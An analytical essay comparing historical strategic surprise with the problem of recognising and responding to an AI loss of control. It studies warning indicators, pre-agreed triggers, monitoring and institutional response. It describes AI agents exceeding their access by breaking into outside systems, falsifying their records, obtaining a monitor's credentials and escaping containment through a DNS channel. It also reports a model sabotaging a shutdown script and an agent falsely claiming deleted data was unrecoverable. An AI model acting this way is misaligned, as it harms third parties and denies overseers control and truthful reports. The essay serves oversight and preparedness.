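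The political scientist Erik Dahl concludes from such cases that surprise attacks succeed mainly because analysts lack precise information about what is about to happen, whereas Wohlstetter had blamed an excess of irrelevant information. Midway fits Dahl's view well, since leaders can do much more if they know where an attack will come than if they have only a general warning of war. But Stalin had the exact date of the German invasion six days in advance. Precise information helps only if the recipient is willing to believe it, and Dahl also compared how receptive American leaders were at Pearl Harbor and at Midway. By Midway, the attack on Pearl Harbor had convinced the US Navy that Japan could cross the Pacific.

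Grabo distinguishes tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or about to start, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to prepare. Without strategic warning, she writes, people may ignore or misinterpret a tactical one, as the lieutenant did with the radar report. People have had plenty of strategic warning about AI, from Bostrom's book in 2014 to Amodei's essay in September 2026. Such warnings don't help an engineer on a night shift identify which odd network traffic matters, but they might make the engineer less likely to dismiss it as a bug.

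These lessons come mostly from failures, which can make warnings look better than they were. Grabo notes that successful warnings may go unnoticed because nobody can prove that an attack would otherwise have happened. She also writes that somebody was probably right in every warning failure, and that the people who were right were more often than not in the minority. This is not a strong argument for listening to dissenters, because somebody may also have predicted an attack in many crises that ended without one. Suppose that 20 out of 200 crises end in an attack, and that somebody predicts each of the 20. If somebody also predicts an attack in 150 of the other 180 crises, then hearing such a prediction raises the chance of an attack only from 10% to about 12%.

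Some expert is nearly always predicting an AI disaster, so a prediction alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if the expert has seen something that the others haven't. Leaders find this hard to judge because, as Betts observes, non-experts struggle to decide between experts who disagree.

### How AI differs from an enemy army

Officials in 1941 knew who their likely enemies were. Americans argued about where and when Japan would strike, and Hitler's aims in the east were well known. Grabo writes that countries rarely even try to hide their long-range objectives, because hiding an aim for years is much harder than hiding the date of an attack. With AI, people disagree about whether there is an enemy at all, and most of the systems they use every day are helpful. Someone who finds suspicious activity has to show that an AI has hostile aims before anyone will discuss what it plans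 to do. This is a good reason to expect that an AI takeover would take longer to recognize than most invasions.

An army also has to move before it can attack. Grabo thought a sudden, massive buildup beyond any defensive need meant a country probably intended to use force, or at least expected to. A hostile AI might need to build very little for itself, because companies are already building data centers and handing work to AI for ordinary commercial reasons. The commercial explanation for a new data center is usually true, unlike the one Germany invented for the troops on the Soviet border.

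Software capabilities can also change faster than weapons capabilities did. Kimmel's estimate of the danger was six weeks out of date because Japan had since solved the torpedo problem. In 2026, newer models took only months to master the AISI test network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to master. A developer could easily base its precautions on what a model from a few months earlier could do.

Stereotypes led Americans to underrate Japan in 1941, and stereotypes about AI could be just as misleading. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* argues that analysts can't escape a stereotype even if they reject parts of it themselves, because it also affects the experts they rely on. People who think of AI as an office tool that makes silly mistakes will explain away an odd log entry, while people who picture a film villain may be waiting for something much more dramatic. Schelling's warning about familiar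 dangers also applies. A company that watches carefully for an AI copying itself to outside servers could be making Short's mistake with the parked planes if the AI were instead gaining influence over the company's managers.

Unlike an enemy state, an AI may be part of the institutions that watch it. Hitler could send Stalin a false explanation, but he couldn't edit the reports from Soviet agents in Berlin. An AI that summarized a company's security logs could do something close to editing such reports. Golikov's career shows that reports can go wrong even without an enemy inside the institution, because the people writing them want to please their superiors. A model that had learned to give users answers they like might similarly distort its summaries, even if it had no harmful goal.

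People have some advantages over AI systems that they never had over foreign governments. They can read a model's written reasoning, although AISI found that this is becoming less reliable. They can also put copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times and see what it does. American analysts would have learned a great deal if they could have put the Japanese naval staff through November 1941 repeatedly. The results mean much less if the model suspects a test, but even an imperfect experiment is better than guessing what a foreign leader thinks.

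Responding to a false alarm is also safer with AI than with a military threat. Grabo points out that mobilizing an army is expensive, frightens the public and may cause the attack it was meant to deter. Fear of provocation held back both Washington and Moscow in 1941. A company that pauses a model for a day loses money and annoys its customers, but it doesn't start a war. The pause could still provoke a hostile AI into acting early to avoid a shutdown, but the AI would be less likely to win than if it had waited. Developers can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence than Stalin's generals had.

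This advantage shrinks as society relies more on a model. Pausing one that ran hospitals and banks would cost more than many mobilizations, and leaders would look for reasons to wait, as they did in 1941. Moretti writes that policymakers tend to put off costly decisions until the warnings are nearly overwhelming.

### Recovering after a surprise

The United States was surprised at Pearl Harbor and won the war anyway. Of the eight battleships in the harbor, six returned to service, and five of those helped defeat a Japanese force in the Philippines in October 1944. Knox estimated in his report that one of the five, the *West Virginia*, would take three months to raise and up to two more years to overhaul. The navy could return the ships to service because it still had its shipyards on the Pacific coast and the oil stored in Hawaii, which the Japanese planes hadn't bombed.

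An earlier warning might even have made things worse. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took over the fleet after Kimmel, wrote in 1965 that it was fortunate the ships had been in port at Pearl Harbor. If Kimmel had taken them out to meet the Japanese without enough air cover, they might have sunk in deep water with most of their trained crews.

The Soviet Union survived much larger losses. In a conversation with Finland's military leader in 1942, Hitler said that Germany had already destroyed more than 34,000 Soviet tanks. He admitted that if anyone had told him a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. Hitler had surprised Stalin almost completely, but he had badly underestimated how much the Soviet Union could lose and still keep fighting.

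Smaller countries didn't have this protection. The Netherlands surrendered within days of the attack in May 1940. Grabo adds that in many cases no amount of warning would have changed the military result, and gives the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 as an example. Warning matters less to a country strong enough to recover from a surprise, and it can't save a country too weak to resist. It matters most to countries that can win only if they prepare.

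People today are in a position somewhat like that of the United States in 1941. If AI agents took over millions of computers tomorrow, people would probably recognize the danger late and suffer great damage. But they would have a good chance of recovering, because they would still run the power plants, the chip factories and the supply chains behind them. As machines take over that work, people move toward the position of the countries in between, and eventually toward that of Czechoslovakia. The same failure to notice could then leave them unable to recover.

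An AI takeover could also happen without any single event that makes the danger obvious. In 1941, the attack on Pearl Harbor left Admiral Kimmel in no doubt about the threat, and the United States then had years to respond. An AI planning a covert takeover would try to avoid any such event until people could no longer stop it, and a gradual loss of control might never produce one.

The histories of Pearl Harbor and Barbarossa are therefore reassuring only about dangers that leave people in control of their own industry. The navy could raise the *West Virginia* because American workers ran the shipyards and took orders from the American government. If Japan had been running those shipyards in December 1941, well and at a good price, the United States would have had to recognize the danger before the attack to be able to recover.

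## Can warning signs be agreed on in advance?

Roberta Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that leaders rarely get an unmistakable signal, so they should decide in advance which actions would be right and feasible in response to ambiguous ones. Thomas Schelling made a similar point in the foreword to her book. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes him as saying that people tend to wait until they are certain a crisis has arrived, and by then they have usually missed their chance to act.

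A prearranged trigger is an agreement to take a particular action when a particular sign appears, whether or not anyone yet knows what the sign means. It lets people argue about the sign in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. They still need time to notice the sign (the detection delay, D), but they can then begin the first response without waiting for the recognition delay, A, to pass. If OpenAI had agreed in the spring of 2026 to pause any run whose agents got onto the internet without permission, it could have paused the run around May 26, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

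### How indications and warning works

During the Cold War, American intelligence services developed a method called indications and warning to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list indicators, the things an enemy would probably do before attacking. They then look for indications, observations of those things. Field hospitals near a border are an indicator, because an army on exercise has little use for them. On February 19, 2022, observers saw Russia setting them up near Ukraine, and the invasion began five days later.

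*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes four steps between an enemy's action and a good response. Someone must collect the evidence, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must decide to act, and the action must be the right one. If each step went right 80% of the time, all four would go right only about 41% of the time. A trigger agreed on in advance would remove the interpretation and decision steps, raising the figure to 64% if the planned action were as good as one chosen at the time.

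Agreeing on the warning signs is harder than it sounds. Copple watched a group of American officers try to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. Each proposed a sign that would make it clear war was coming, and the others rejected it. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. These officers were colleagues with a long history of wars to study, whereas people who want to define the signs of an AI takeover have no past cases.

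A group can also agree on the wrong signs. Before the Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence believed Egypt wouldn't attack until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. This informal checklist was known as "the Concept", and because of it, Israeli analysts watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had dropped the opening air campaign from its plan and sent ground troops across the Suez Canal instead. It had also held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so troops there looked normal.

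Before the 1973 war, Egypt had to work around a checklist of warning signs that Israel kept private. AI models, by contrast, learn from public text, which now includes lists of the signs that would reveal a hostile AI. A capable model could avoid those signs, or produce harmless versions of them until people stopped paying attention.

### Seven indicators

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied the method to AI. Its working group, which included people from AI companies, safety organizations and universities, settled on seven indicators.

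| Indicator | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing an aim while appearing to obey | Models acted covertly less often when they suspected a test |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting susceptible people | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were easiest to manipulate |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight |
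| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or correction | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Getting access, money or computing power without permission | OpenAI's agents took administrator rights on a server |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | A game-playing agent ran past the coins it was supposed to collect |
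| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safe behavior | Models became less safe over repeated updates |

Every example except the server comes from the February report. None of the cases in that report was labeled as unauthorized resource acquisition. By August, the institute had found such behavior in all three sets of incidents it reviewed, including the attack on Hugging Face. So the list served its purpose by including a behavior to look for before there was much evidence of it.

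### Which level was the July attack?

The institute also proposed warning levels from 0 to 5, modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits the definitions of four of those levels.

| Level | Part of the definition | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere | Doesn't fit |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations | The agents were taking a test at OpenAI |
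| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, meaning real-world use | The agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 3 | Two or more indicators in the same system | The agents took access they weren't given, in pursuit of the wrong goal |
| 4 | Three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Some agents also falsified their records, and Hugging Face had to rebuild systems |
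| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, with corrective measures failing | Doesn't fit, because OpenAI cut the agents off |

The case for Level 4 is quite strong. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports at least 96 transcripts with successful falsification. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and that agents inside OpenAI later obtained the credentials for a security tool that was supposed to monitor them.

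The case for Level 1 is that all this happened during an evaluation with some safeguards deliberately turned off. But Level 1 requires indications to appear exclusively in research settings, and Hugging Face's servers were a business setting. The framework doesn't specify whether to classify the incident by the setting of the company testing the agents or that of the company they harmed.

On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to this attack and the similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The incidents had reached production systems and shared one indicator. Outside investigators had not yet reported the falsified records, so the new evidence might justify a higher level now. But the think tank had already counted three indicators in the worst AISI case, in which an agent used invented identities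 to promote malicious code. The definition of Level 4 includes having three indicators in a single case.

The Level 4 definition joins its conditions with semicolons, so a reader can't tell whether one is enough or all are necessary. The AISI case and the July attack both reach Level 4 if one is enough, but neither does if all are necessary, because the list also includes widespread incidents in production. It is also unclear whether the levels apply to a single incident or to the state of the world.

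The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) gives a simpler test for the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which is whether people can still reverse what is happening. By this test the July attack was at most Level 3, since people did reverse it. But nobody could have been sure of that while the attack was under way, and an AI can mislead people about whether they can reverse the damage. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database also falsely told the company that the data couldn't be restored. A hostile AI would have more reason to assure people, falsely, that they could still undo everything.

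Stix and colleagues use a different scale, which grades the outcome instead of the AI's behavior. On that scale, an attack that people contained within days would probably be rated differently, as a "deviation", the mildest category.

Agreeing on indicators in advance settles which facts to look for. This let the think tank publish a reasoned classification 16 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and it lets critics point to the exact words they disagree with. People can still disagree about how serious the facts are. In this case they can also disagree about what to do, because the February report doesn't attach a specific action to any level. OpenAI's staff could have agreed on Level 4 and still argued about whether to stop the test.

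### Acting without a diagnosis

A trigger works better if a machine or a junior employee can check whether it has been met. India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, now asks AI developers to stop a run automatically if an agent touches a third party's system, according to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent was scheming, and it would have ended the run of each agent that reached Hugging Face on first contact, as long as OpenAI's systems could detect the connection.

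Eurasia Review takes a similar approach to military AI. Its only test is whether accountable people can, in the time they have, prevent, interrupt or contain what a system does outside its authority. Nobody has to prove that the system meant to defy anyone.

People can act quickly on an ambiguous sign. When AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had already been misbehaving for at least several days, so the trigger shortened the time to act (A) but not the time to detect the problem (D).

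Triggers agreed on in advance will often cause false alarms, and people will keep them only if the response causes little disruption. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs going at any time and pauses one of them for a day every week after a false alarm. It loses 52 run-days a year out of 365,000, or about 0.014% of its work. If it paused all 1,000 runs each time, it would lose 14% of its work and would soon abolish the rule. Israel's plan in 1973 depended on a large response, calling up its reserves. It expected 48 hours of clear warning to do this, but Egypt made sure that the warning never came.

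Narrow responses have a drawback too. The July agents communicated through a shared server, so pausing one run would have left the others working. A sensible set of triggers would pause only the run that showed a warning sign, then pause more runs if the same sign appeared in a second one.

### Watching from outside the laboratories

An AI company has reasons not to report worrying signs, or to interpret them generously. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London with British government funding, tries to find such signs without the companies' help. It searches the social network X for screenshots and shared links that show an AI misbehaving.

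For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or shock. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

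About three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest passing score, which means the evidence was partial, the behavior minor or the source doubtful. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most cases are less dramatic. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

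To check the scoring, two experts and nine models graded the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' joint verdict. That is good for a small sample, but a Claude model's scores determine which reports of misbehavior count, including reports about Claude.

Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. More talk about AI therefore can't explain the whole rise, but more use of agents might. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents would rise fivefold without any model behaving worse. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks there were.

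Later counts are harder to interpret. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The count nearly doubled, as news outlets reported, but it only returned to about the level of the month that ended on March 12. OpenAI also disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and the publicity may have led more people to post about their own agents.

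The Observatory probably misses far more than it finds, because somebody has to notice the behavior, think it matters and post it on X. Most of the people who do are software developers. The Observatory is also a poor way to detect a covert takeover, since the AI would try to keep people from noticing its behavior. It could not have detected the July attack early either, because the agents were working inside OpenAI and had no user to complain.

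*Signals in the Noise* lists twelve traces that outsiders could look for. Its interviewees had the most confidence in network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An escaped agent that couldn't take its own model with it would have to send each step of its reasoning through one of these companies. Monitoring this traffic wouldn't detect an agent on its developer's own computers, or one using a smaller model on a private machine.

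Another sign from the study, which came out a few weeks before the July attack, fits that attack closely. The interviewees recommended looking for a mismatch between ability and purpose, such as the skills of a state intelligence service applied to something trivial. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to cheat on a test. An outside analyst who saw the break-in might have suspected an AI from that mismatch alone.

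Outside monitoring has had mixed results so far. In early October, independent researchers traced a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from Alibaba's mapping service. But according to The New Indian Express, a CERT-In advisory describes AI models that read confidential records at several Indian organizations, apparently without the organizations noticing. In every case, the AI developer found the intrusion in its own records and chose to report it. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection still lagged behind what the models can do.

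### Watching the leverage too

All seven indicators concern how an AI behaves. They may show that a loss of control has begun, but not how long people have left to reverse it. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs would help estimate that time, as would watching for particular steps toward self-sufficient AI.

Those steps might include robots that repair other robots, a chip factory that runs for a month without staff, or a mine that keeps producing through a strike. People could agree to watch for them even if they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

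The two kinds of sign are most useful together. If leverage will last another twenty years, a company has time to investigate a Level 3 incident for a year. If it will last two years, and shutting the systems down would take one of them, the same investigation would use up all the remaining time. So a trigger that is too sensitive today may be about right later, and people could agree now to make it more sensitive as the number of human workers falls.

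### Do warning shots build agreement?

Some people hope that an incident will serve as a warning shot and frighten people into acting while they still can, which checklists can't do. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the July attack a clear warning shot for policymakers, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI itself called it one "for the world".

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the opposing view, that people explain away each incident as incompetence or a contrived test. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, had made a broader argument, drawing on a 1968 experiment in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so 10% of the time.

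Students in one experiment could all see smoke, but each saw the others sitting calmly and stayed put. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know at once that leaving is socially acceptable. He expected no such signal for advanced AI. He thought that however close it was, respectable people could still say it was decades away, and anyone who reacted would look foolish.

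His essay was about recognizing that advanced AI was near, but its argument also applies to recognizing a loss of control. In 2026, it suggests looking at whether the July attack made it acceptable to react.

The attack did serve as a warning to a considerable extent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who rarely agree about regulation, all called for slower development. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the means to slow down. The attack also prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three break-ins, the earliest from April. This search is the best evidence for the hopeful view, because an incident at one company led another to find break-ins it had missed.

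The other side can point to how people explained the attack. Recorded Future, a security company, thought the bigger problem was how OpenAI ran its models (*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*). Others said the agents had only done what their training rewarded. In September, Shinde (2026) reported in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* that the Indian government still saw no reason to slow down.

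These explanations have some basis in fact. OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off, and the agents were pursuing a test score. But "it was only a test" is a weaker defense than it sounds. In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading a harmful software package would be a real attack, concluded that the internet it could access must be simulated, and uploaded the package, which ran on fifteen real systems. Attack Surface AI adds that OpenAI had paused a different model, already in internal use, partly because that model had disguised its actions to get past a monitor.

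In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that AI would necessarily escape human control. According to The Indian Express, the incidents led them to admit that companies had adopted fewer basic precautions than the two had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. They still didn't conclude that people were losing control, since the agents were pursuing assigned tasks and people could intervene. The incidents therefore changed their views, but mostly about security. Both sides now want better monitoring but disagree about whether to slow down.

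A larger incident might settle that. NDTV's *Opportunities Or 'Losing Control'?* reports AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that governments would need something like Chernobyl before they acted. But an incident large enough to convince everyone might be too large to reverse. Suppose incidents become rarer in proportion to their severity, so that those ten times as severe are a tenth as common. If people can recover from anything up to ten times the severity that would convince them, there is a 10% chance that the first convincing incident is also irreversible. If they can recover only from incidents up to twice that severity, the chance is 50%. As machines take over the work of supporting AI, people can recover from less, so waiting to be convinced gets riskier.

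Skeptics could reduce this risk by saying beforehand what would convince them. The Indian Express suggests three kinds of evidence: agents that pursue goals of their own, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through the controls meant to contain them. The July agents arguably did the third already, because they got back online two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server they had taken over. A skeptic could reply that OpenAI was repairing a server and didn't know there were agents to contain. Copple's officers would recognize this dispute, which is much easier to settle before the next incident than during it.

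## How quickly could institutions act on a warning?

OpenAI adopted a prearranged trigger in August 2026, and its staff had to use it about a month later. They only needed to stop one agent on the company's own computers. Stopping an AI that had spread further would require decisions from the company's leaders, then from a government, and perhaps from several governments at once. Each step takes longer than the last and does more damage if the warning is false.

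### From an alert to a stopped run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

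Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the test they let continue on June 27 unless they could show the alert was false. But the rule takes effect only once the system flags something, so it doesn't limit the detection delay, D. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives, so the system may miss some plans entirely.

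OpenAI gave an agent a research question to answer without the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that on Sunday, September 20, the agent got stuck and tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked it. The agent then found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to pass messages to the chatbot. It first sent a simple question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task.

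According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's July incident lasted about 69 days from the first message to containment, so a total of under three hours is a huge improvement. Even so, staff took about two and a half hours, five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, perhaps because they assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. That could be long enough for an AI to copy a large model's weights, which might be about one terabyte and would then take about two hours and 15 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. The channel this agent found was probably far too slow for that, but a faster one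 might not be.

### From one run to the whole company

Stopping every copy of a model is harder than stopping one run. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 folders that agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models behind most of the attack. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers, staff had missed one version, which turned up on July 29.

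OpenAI's on-call responders can already end an experiment, and the company is building a tool that can stop every test or agent of a given type across the company. It is also clarifying who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. For larger questions, an internal group of safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security.

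OpenAI's leaders paused training twice in 2026. After the July attack, they stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models they intended to release, and their largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, they stopped the affected run and within five days extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by their most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on October 1.

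During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found several ways to reach the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It said it hadn't found a route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found a flaw during a review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs.

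Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the improvements after July were insufficient. That is right about containment, because an agent escaped about a month after OpenAI announced them. OpenAI's reaction to incidents had improved much more. In May, a team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and nobody stopped the training. In September, OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models after a single agent asked a chatbot for help.

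OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a pause gives competitors time to catch up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company gains little by stopping alone. Anthropic still announced a delay in training its next model on November 30. Companies can evidently slow down without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

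Companies could slow down together so that none falls behind, but this may be legally risky. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call for slower development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Lawmakers could decide in advance when rival companies may agree to a safety pause, which would be much easier than arguing about it during an emergency.

### Telling a government

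Governments mostly depend on companies to tell them about an incident. Zhang and colleagues compare the main deadlines for doing so.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
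| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these deadlines would have helped much in July. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, so almost all of the delay came before the discovery. The 24-hour rule probably wouldn't have applied, because the attack doesn't seem to have put anyone in physical danger.

The rules may also miss models that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the attack. This is a serious gap because companies usually run their newest and most capable models internally before releasing them.

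Some governments learned of incidents much later. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Much of this delay was probably D, because OpenAI was still searching old records for incidents nobody had noticed at the time.

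News can also come from outsiders. The research firm Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this by late September, and the department found no sign that the attempt had succeeded.

RAND's report on emergency preparedness, by Somani and colleagues, recommends that governments create channels for employees of AI companies to report problems directly, with protection for whistleblowers, in case a company is slow or reluctant to act. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting and track large computing resources. A direct channel could have helped in late May, when a team at OpenAI knew about the message board and the leaders of the later response did not, but only if someone on that team had thought the messages worth reporting.

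The US Senate opened an investigation into OpenAI after the attack. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role, the bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had still not become law.

### Who could order a shutdown?

A government that receives a report still needs the power to act on it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers suit a product on the market better than a model running only inside its developer's laboratory.

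The United States has some emergency powers that could apply, but Congress wrote them for other dangers. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming that a war or threat of war exists. Lawyers could argue for days about whether escaped software counts as a threat of war. The act also doesn't clearly cover a data center that keeps computing after it is disconnected from the network.

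China has a more general system for emergencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, its "One Plan, Three Systems" framework sets out who is responsible for what and how to mobilize resources quickly. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor. In September, guidance for generative AI set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

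In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in China. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete their emails or essential business data.

But OpenClaw was a public product with visible faults, and officials were restricting its use in organizations they already controlled. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for AI catastrophes remain underdeveloped, because its rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and decide beforehand what to do if they find any. China's existing chain of command could shorten the response delay, R, once its leaders recognized a loss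 of control, but it would do less to shorten the recognition delay, A.

### An attack of unknown origin

RAND has tried to find out what American officials would do if they didn't know who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, including everyone in the fourth run, and the rest were analysts.

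At the start of the game, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to do, and the game then moves forward a week. They learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

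In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | What it would require from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Nothing, as China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
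| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close and immediate cooperation |

The United States could hardly send forces toward Taiwan and ask China to help secure the world's networks at the same time. A wrong guess about who was responsible could also be difficult to undo, because if American leaders mobilized against China and then learned that an AI was responsible, they would need help from a government they had just threatened.

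Players therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures allow R to start before A ends.

Acting early matters a great deal if the agents are multiplying. Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every day and officials need a week to identify the attacker. By the end of the week, there would be 128 times as many infected machines. If isolating suspicious data centers on the first day lengthened the doubling time to two days, there would be only about 11 times as many.

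RAND wrote the week into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how fast officials could identify a rogue AI. The players didn't have to investigate anything, and the confirmation they received was correct. A real government might wait much longer, or get a confident answer that was wrong. Girven counts 52 exercises on nine crisis scenarios in RAND's wider series. Exercises this short can show what officials would want to know and do, but not how long it would take them.

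In July 2026, identifying the attacker also took about a week from the day Hugging Face cut off the agents. That case was probably easier than most, because the agents had left clues and OpenAI was willing to admit its role.

A wrong guess about who was behind the attack could have hurt Hugging Face too. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model helped with the defense. If American officials had blamed China and cut off Chinese software, they might have taken away the company's best tool.

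### What the players found missing

Players in every run wanted to shut down the infected machines, but they doubted that the US government could. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and they had no detailed list of what to unplug first. The companies that make and run the machines would have to help, and some of those companies are abroad. The government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about how the AI was behaving.

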